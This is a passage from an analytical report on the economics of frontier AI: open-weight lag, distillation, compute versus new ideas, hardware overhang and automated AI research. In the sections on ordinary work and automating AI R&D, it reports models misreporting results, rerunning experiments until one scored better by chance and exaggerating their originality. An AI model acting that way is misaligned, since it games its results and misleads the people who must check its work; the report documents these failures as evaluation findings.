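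The lag is also longer in computer security. Barry estimates it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous of these skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

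All these comparisons use public release dates, but Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Three to four months is a fair estimate of the lag on ordinary tests, but it could easily be twice as long on difficult, unfamiliar work.

Followers could catch up quickly and still spend as much on research, because they might run just as many experiments. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai to test this, but the result was inconclusive. They mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which could be a sign of distillation, but a model can also learn to do this from Claude's text on the web. Anthropic's evidence of distillation by Z.ai dates from a year after the spending in the comparison, so it is inconclusive too.

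### The incentive to pay for the original

Cheap imitation makes it harder for the first developer to recover its costs. If competition removes most of the profit once a rival catches up, building first pays only when:

**monthly profit from the new capability × months of lead > cost of developing it**

If a capability costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month until a rival matches it, the developer needs a six-month lead to break even. With a four-month lead it loses $1 billion, and with an eight-month lead it makes $1 billion. If investors expect the shorter lead, they may refuse to fund the work, even though customers would benefit from it.

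Cheaper rivals already put pressure on the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index that Willison cites, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and costs twice as much. One investor told Axios that open models could eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and cost up to 50 times less.

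But the remaining 5% could include the most valuable work. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Many people still pay for the best model available. Revenue figures support this for now. Early in 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, even though open-weight models were only about four months behind.

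Having many customers may also help a leader stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train their models directly on feedback from users. The developer of an open-weight model gets less of this feedback, because many people run the model on their own machines.

A leader can also protect its lead by restricting access to its models. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public, and it observed no attempts to distil them. But a model with few customers brings in less money to pay for its development. Governments could protect leaders too, by restricting open-weight models. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

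If leaders cut their spending because of imitation, their rivals would suffer too. Distillation works best when the teacher model is better than the student model, so once the rivals had caught up, they would have to pay for much more of their own research.

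## Does general intelligence still need a discovery, or only more computing?

Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence still needs a discovery or only more computing, and no result so far settles the question. The achievements of 2026 make it less likely that AI needs one major new idea to match people at most intellectual work. But someone could still discover a method that does the same work with far less computing, which would make advanced AI much cheaper to develop.

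The cost of developing general intelligence depends on the answer. If today's methods can reach it with enough computing, they will need a very large number of FLOP, and the first to succeed will be developers who can spend billions of dollars. If the field needs many more small improvements, the computing required will fall each year, as it has for the past decade. If one essential idea is missing, no budget is large enough today, but the cost could become very low soon after someone finds it.

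### Computers as fast as a brain

One of the oldest ways to estimate how much computing general intelligence needs is to compare computers with the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

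The estimate starts from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job computers could already imitate. As Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* explains, the retina sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image. It handles about ten images a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

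**100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 images a second × 100,000 = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second**

Estimates of the computing needed to match the human brain depend on how one scales up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls estimating 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in 1974 and 10<sup>13</sup> in the mid-1980s. His estimate rose to 10<sup>14</sup> when he compared the volumes of the retina and the brain instead of their numbers of neurons.

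Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One method counts the signals between neurons and estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce their effect, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith judges overall that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain.

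An Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and has a top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Moravec's estimate is a tenth of that, or about $2,600 worth of hardware. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy it by about 2028, so his hardware forecast has held up well.

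A real program would need about three H100s to reach 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 35% utilisation, and ten at 10%. Memory could require many more chips. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If a program had to store one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes, which is the combined fast memory of about 540 GB200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, these would cost about $1,080 an hour.

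### Why speed does not supply the method

Fast hardware can be useless without a good method. A program that finds the shortest route through 30 cities by checking every possible order would take about 280 million years at 10<sup>15</sup> checks a second. A method from 1962, which saves the best route through each group of cities and reuses it, needs about 10<sup>12</sup> steps, and the same machine could do those in about a thousandth of a second. Measuring the machine's speed would not reveal this difference, and we likewise learn little about how a brain thinks from its speed. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that someone already has the right software.

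Moravec and his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed about whether AI needed a discovery or more computing power. In the 1970s, AI researchers used computers that did about a million operations a second. McCarthy thought this was fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied in Hanson and Moravec (1998) that McCarthy and others had copied only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and a huge store of knowledge.

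Moravec was right that those computers were much too slow. Robots began to drive long distances in the 1990s, when researchers' computers had become about 100 times faster. McCarthy was also right that important ideas were missing. The transformer, for example, was not introduced until 2017.

### The hardware overhang

If the ideas come last, the first general AI may arrive in a world that already has enough chips to run it in huge numbers. This is a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, developed the idea by examining an argument that Moravec and others had made:

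1. Within a few decades, computing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap.
2. Once it is cheap, researchers will probably write human-level software within about two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Carlsmith's central figure suggests that the first step has already happened. If we count from 2023, when an H100 cost about $30,000, the second step implies human-level software by about 2043. But that step is weak, because cheap hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to write the software.

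The order of events affects how many systems the world gets at first:

**copies = FLOP/s available ÷ FLOP/s each copy needs**

If hardware is the limit, researchers will know the method before they can afford to run it. In 1974, Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine with 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. If that had been fast enough and the method had existed, the project would have produced one very expensive AI, and more would have followed as chips became cheaper.

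If software is the limit, the chips needed to run human-level AI will exist before the software does. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If one H100 is enough for a human-level AI, the company could have run a million copies as soon as it had the software. Salamon (2011) adds that spare hardware could make each copy think much faster than a person. This surplus of hardware, called an overhang, grows the longer the discovery takes. If the world's computing triples every year, a five-year delay multiplies the number of copies that could be run by 243.

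In his summary of the paper, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concludes that an early transition to advanced AI is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. When hardware is the limit, anyone can use chip prices to estimate roughly when the system will become affordable, but there is no similar trend for predicting when someone will find a missing idea.

Some limits of real hardware would shrink the overhang. If each copy needed its own 100 terabytes of memory, 1 million H100s with 80 gigabytes each could run only 800 copies. A very different method might also run poorly on today's chips, which are designed for the large, regular calculations that current models use. Most of the chips would also be busy with other work, but this would matter less because a company could switch its chips to the new system within days if that were more profitable.

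A more serious objection is that the discovery itself may need large experiments. The economist Robin Hanson raised an early version of this objection in 1998, when he asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one any researcher has. If the largest machines matter most, the companies that own them will probably make the discovery, and other people will see partial successes first. Some of the most valuable innovations so far have shown their full benefit only in large training runs, which supports the view that the largest machines matter most.

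Large developers also use up part of the overhang by putting each useful idea into a bigger training run almost at once. This leaves little idle hardware for ideas that build on current models. A large overhang requires a method that needs far less computing than the models already in use.

### The case for more computing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the general case for computing in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that used search and learning to take advantage of more computing eventually did much better. Sutton concludes that researchers should look for general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

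The essay's lesson is about which ideas tend to work best. It doesn't imply that new ideas are unnecessary, because search and learning are themselves ideas.

Ajeya Cotra turned a similar view into a forecast in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, the funder that also published Carlsmith's work. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then compared these estimates with how much compute developers could afford each year as chips and methods improved and budgets grew.

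The low end is the computing one brain does while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain does 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a billion seconds (about 32 years). That costs about $1.6 million at the price used for the $800 million training run. The high end is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. At the same price, this would cost more than a billion times the world's yearly economic output.

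Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how much training a neural network as large as the brain might need. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Her range is wide enough that general intelligence could need only more computing and still be too expensive to develop.

The $800 million run would already use 500 times as much arithmetic as a growing brain. People who believe in scale can explain this gap by the fact that evolution prepared the brain to learn, while a model's weights start out random. On this view, a model needs much more training than a child, but nothing essential is missing. Critics see the gap as evidence that current models learn in the wrong way.

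Several prominent researchers sided with the critics in 2025. Sutton said language models were a poor starting point because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the age of scaling was over and the field had returned to an age of research. Yann LeCun left Meta to work on models that learn how the physical world behaves, because he doubts language models can reach human-level intelligence.

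These statements came before the strongest results of 2026. They also don't imply that general intelligence will be cheap to develop. Sutskever, for instance, expects the new research to use very large computers. If general intelligence needs three or four new ideas as well as large training runs, rich developers would still have an advantage.

### The case for a compact undiscovered method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He predicts that they will never be able to start a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, however much their developers improve them.

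Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he interprets as one learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. The brain's design has changed little since humans split from chimpanzees, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. People also learn new trades without needing a different brain design.

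Byrnes suggests that training the new system would take less than a thousandth of the compute that the largest language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, a tenth of what SmolLM3 took. That much compute would cost about $32,000. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of that time could run a human-level AI, after a few years of work to make the software efficient.

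Byrnes also thinks it would take little research to get from the first impressive version to a system far better than people at almost everything. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, over two years at most. Thirty person-years would cost about $10 million at $330,000 each. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, so a government that watched only large data centres might miss the project.

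Byrnes acknowledges that these are personal guesses. He puts the discovery 5 to 25 years away but doesn't calculate how much research is needed. The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that the last steps would be quick, because a method that can be described briefly can still take decades to find and more years to get working well.

A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* makes this objection in detail. The basic recipe for a language model would fit in a guide of about 30 pages, but making the models as good as they are took many years of research. A new method would also start out inefficient. The reply argues that someone would train a weaker system on a large cluster, and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman one on a gaming computer.

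Suppose the first version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a growing brain, as the reply suggests it might. That is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which costs about $1.6 billion, and only a few developers can afford it. If the cost then falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, as in the earlier example of a follower, it reaches $1.6 million in about 4.6 years. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, it takes about 2.6 years. A new method might improve faster than language models have, but small groups would probably still build it later than those few developers.

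Byrnes answers that progress would take years only if something specific held it back, and he can't see what that would be. Once researchers understood the brain's main method, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them with the details. He compares the process to the development of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, where he says reaching skilled human level was hard but going far beyond it took little extra work. According to the reply, this last step took an estimated 30 to 300 times as much compute, and chess and Go programs both needed many years to progress from good amateurs to champions.

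*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects the idea that a team could discover the hidden keys of intelligence and then make its AI many orders of magnitude more efficient. If the brain is already close to the physical limits, there is much less to gain. But this argument only limits how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. A new method might still come close to that efficiency, which would be a large saving over current training runs.

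### The evidence from mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

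This counts against one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting language models to stall. He argues that they get almost all their power from imitating human text, so it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. But Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Reinforcement learning probably helps explain the difference.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), however, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is strong evidence that an AI can contribute original ideas to very difficult research, but weaker evidence that it can choose a problem and run the whole project.

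Mathematics is also unusually favourable for AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. A manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and may never know whether someone else would have been better. Success in mathematics can't show whether the same training works when feedback is slow and unclear.

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate that a problem can resist experts for a long time and still have a simple solution. The proof that now exists gives his analogy little support, because it is enormous. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. Someone may still find a short proof.

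Tests of unfamiliar puzzles support the same conclusion as the mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said general intelligence had arrived. The organisation behind the puzzles called the result a genuine advance in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence, according to the software company MindStudio.

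### The evidence from ordinary work

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including planning research and designing charts. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models still failed, because a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. The AIs generally did better on clearly defined work, such as programming, than on work where they had to infer from examples what was wanted.

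Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models fell short again in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index. So a model can do very well on standard tests and still lack something that matters at work.

These tests can't show why a model fails. It might lack some essential ability, such as learning from experience after its release, or its developer might have trained it on too few similar tasks. Fixing the second problem takes more data and computing but no great discovery.

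If one missing idea were blocking progress, scores on open-ended work should stop rising even as developers spend more. That hasn't happened so far. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The best average score rose by 17 points between October and November, though OpenAI's best score stayed the same and the two rounds may not be fully comparable. The evaluator METR also finds rapid improvement in skills useful for AI research, but warns that these skills are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

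The dispute is partly about how to define general intelligence. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". That standard leaves out most whole jobs. Byrnes's test, building a billion-dollar company without help, is far harder, and no result from 2026 comes close to meeting it.

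The evidence best fits a gradual path, with more computing and many smaller ideas both contributing. AI systems' failures at ordinary work mean that a major discovery may still be missing, but their steady improvement gives little reason to assume so. A compact, brain-like method remains possible even if general intelligence doesn't require one. Researchers could find it after expensive systems have already reached general intelligence, and it could then make those systems cheap to reproduce.

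### What each answer implies for cost

The table combines these arguments with the prices from earlier sections. The last column uses Byrnes's numbers where he gives them, so it describes an extreme case.

| | More computing is enough | Many small ideas are missing | One large idea is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Billions of dollars for the first system, with costs at the frontier rising about 3.5× a year until someone succeeds | Billions a year for research and training, while the cost of matching an older system falls several-fold each year | Unknown until someone finds the idea, then perhaps $32,000 for training and up to $10 million for staff |
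| Running cost | High at first, perhaps thousands of dollars for a hard task, then falling quickly | Similar, with sudden drops when a new method saves computing | About $2 an hour if one chip is enough, or over $1,000 if each copy needs 100 terabytes of memory |
| Warning time | Probably years, as each model does more of the work | Probably years, with some surprises | Two years at most, or several if the first version needs a large cluster |
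| Likely builders | A few very rich companies or governments | The leading laboratories, with followers some months behind | Any of thousands of small groups, unless a large laboratory gets there first |

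## What happens to costs when AI does the research?

If AI systems did the research, a developer would spend less on staff and more on chips. Progress could also speed up without extra chips, because better methods would let the same hardware run more AI researchers. Whether it does depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much computing the experiments need. In 2026 tests, AI handled the engineering in research projects but did badly at choosing ideas and judging whether they had worked.

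### How the loop works

Suppose a developer has a model that can do everything its researchers do, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. The copies look for better methods. If they find one that halves the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which then look for the next improvement.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the machines may run out of easy improvements or lack something they need, such as data or chips for experiments.

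The simple version of the loop also assumes that better methods make models cheaper to run, but many improvements mainly make training cheaper, so the developer gets a more capable model instead of more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate effects. A cheaper model supplies more labour for tasks that AI can already do, while a more capable one reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. That share can matter more than the number of copies. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if the copies do everything else instantly.

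### Returns to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with an equation that economists often use for research:

**yearly increase in *A* = θ × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *R*<sup>λ</sup>**

*A* is the efficiency of the methods, *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

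If copies of a model do all the research on a fixed set of chips, research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>φ + λ − 1</sup>, so progress speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. The same condition is easier to interpret as a ratio:

**returns to research = λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1**

With returns of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The next table shows what different returns imply if the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1.

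| Returns to research | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 119 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 35 months |

With returns of 1.9, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 43 months. That is impossible, so the returns would have to fall at some point. But five doublings would already cut the computing needed by a factor of 32.

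Researchers can estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research inputs. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews this method and others. Output and inputs are both hard to measure. Economists have used patents to measure output, for example, and research spending or the number of researchers to measure inputs. In one survey of such studies, adding more research effort brought fairly strong diminishing returns, probably because it is hard to divide research among many people. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work even more than people do.

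Whitfill and Wu take the estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho to mean that returns above 1 are possible, though the evidence is mixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more confident that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

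More recent work by Ho and Whitfill gives central estimates of returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This value depends on the assumed rate of progress. If effort triples each year, a yearly efficiency gain of 1.6× implies returns of 0.43, and a gain of 10× implies returns of 2.1. People who disagree about how fast methods improve can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the loop would speed up.

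### Experiments need chips too

Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments already take most of the computing that developers spend on research. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share them for their experiments. They could make up for this only if better thinking can replace experiments, for example if they choose more promising ideas or learn more from small tests.

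Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

***F* = [γ × *K*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) × *L*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>**

*F* is the useful research effort, *K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of labour relative to computing leads a developer to use about 2% more labour per unit of computing.

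Suppose σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal. Each exponent inside the brackets is then −1, and the formula becomes:

***F* = 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*)**

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *F* is 1. As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches 0 and *F* approaches 2, so unlimited free labour only doubles research effort. The table compares this case with higher elasticities, with computing fixed at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup> × *L*<sup>1 − γ</sup>.

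| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing, so the loop speeds up if returns to research are above 1. If it is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and the loop speeds up if φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1. If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

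The ceiling can still be very high. With equal weights, it is 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 but 512 for an elasticity of 0.9. A developer could make enormous progress before reaching a ceiling that high, so whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters less over a few years than the formal condition suggests.

In reply to this objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed set of chips could therefore run more experiments as methods improve, and each new model would take less time to train. The argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the next release, the efficiency gains help much less, because better methods improve the experiments and the release equally. The developer gets a more capable model but can't run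 any more experiments close to its scale.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, that suggests computing can replace labour. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

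The answer changes completely with what the researchers count as an input:

| Sample or method | σ, counting research compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the right-hand column, Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute of the company's training runs, since larger models may need larger experiments. Cheaper chips then bring little benefit, because the models grow faster than the price of computing falls. The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value it can take. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

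The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated a very different split for that year, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the estimate based on near-frontier experiments. Even the higher estimate falls below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

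Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

Automation could also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose a model's computing cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that cost to nothing, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as in making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

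### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the figures with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

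*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

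The rise since February is striking, but a model from the same family did the rating, and the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress. If 26% of the work took no staff time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. Research would speed up by less than that if the remaining tasks were the ones holding it up.

AP (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier, citing an outside assessment by the evaluator METR. The evidence is hard to check because the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of what METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic's spending on computing was also growing about fourfold a year, so the faster pace doesn't show that development would speed up with a fixed number of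 chips.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. They had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

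Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower speed. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and exaggerated how original their methods were. A person would have to check all their results, which reduces the saving on staff. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human method still couldn't match it, so finding the idea was not the only difficulty. But the test covers only one invention, and failing at it is weak evidence about whether AI can find easier improvements.

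Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models, and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

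The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers, but their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped them. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

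Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. Much of that development may consist of improving a score that software can measure, and agents already beat skilled people at some such tasks. There is also evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

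Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close developers are to a self-sustaining acceleration. They use Epoch AI's capability index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their condition is:

**returns to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1**

The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its training compute, or the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of about 2.7. With returns of 1, each point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That model scored 16 points higher than one that had given little measurable help, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold. The staff probably also overestimated the benefit.

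The gap between 9% and 15% is only partly reassuring, because the threshold falls to about 8% if returns to research are 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. Each new model may also help more than the last. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it finds their help increasingly valuable. But faster coding raises total research effort less than it raises an engineer's output, because experiments still take time and chips.

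### What changes in a developer's budget

When AI agents replace researchers, the developer pays for chip time instead of salaries. The saving is limited, because the largest companies already spend much less on staff than on computing. The larger effect comes from using far more research labour than the developer could have hired.

Suppose a developer divides its research budget equally between staff and experiments, and agents then do the staff's work at a hundredth of the price. This is roughly the ratio between the $165 an hour for a researcher and the running cost of a copy calculated earlier. The production function gives the cheapest way to divide the same budget:

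| Elasticity | Share spent on agents | Share spent on experiments | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 91% | 3.3× |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10× |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 50× |

In every case, almost the whole budget goes on computing. If experiments are hard to replace, cheap labour mostly frees money for more experiments. The gain is also smaller for a developer that already spends little on staff. If staff costs are 20% of the budget and the elasticity is 0.5, research effort rises by only half.

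Automation favours whoever has the most chips. Suppose two developers have equally good research teams, but one has ten times as much computing for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, the larger developer does only 1.8 times as much research, because it doesn't have enough people to use its chips well. If both developers then get unlimited AI labour, the larger one does ten times as much research as the smaller one. A small company can then no longer make up for having few chips by hiring better researchers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario for full automation in which computing is the only limit on the pace of progress.

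Faster progress in methods could offset this advantage by making each capability cheaper to reach. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can train the leader's current model once methods are 100 times as efficient, though by then the leader would have moved further ahead. A 100-fold gain takes about four years if efficiency grows 3× a year, two years at 10×, and 16 months if automation raises the rate to 30×.

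A smaller developer benefits from new methods only if they reach it and work at its scale. A company whose AI agents do the research has fewer employees who could take its methods to a competitor, and it has less reason to publish them if they are its main advantage. Some of the most valuable methods may help only in very large training runs.

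## Can developers earn back what they spend?
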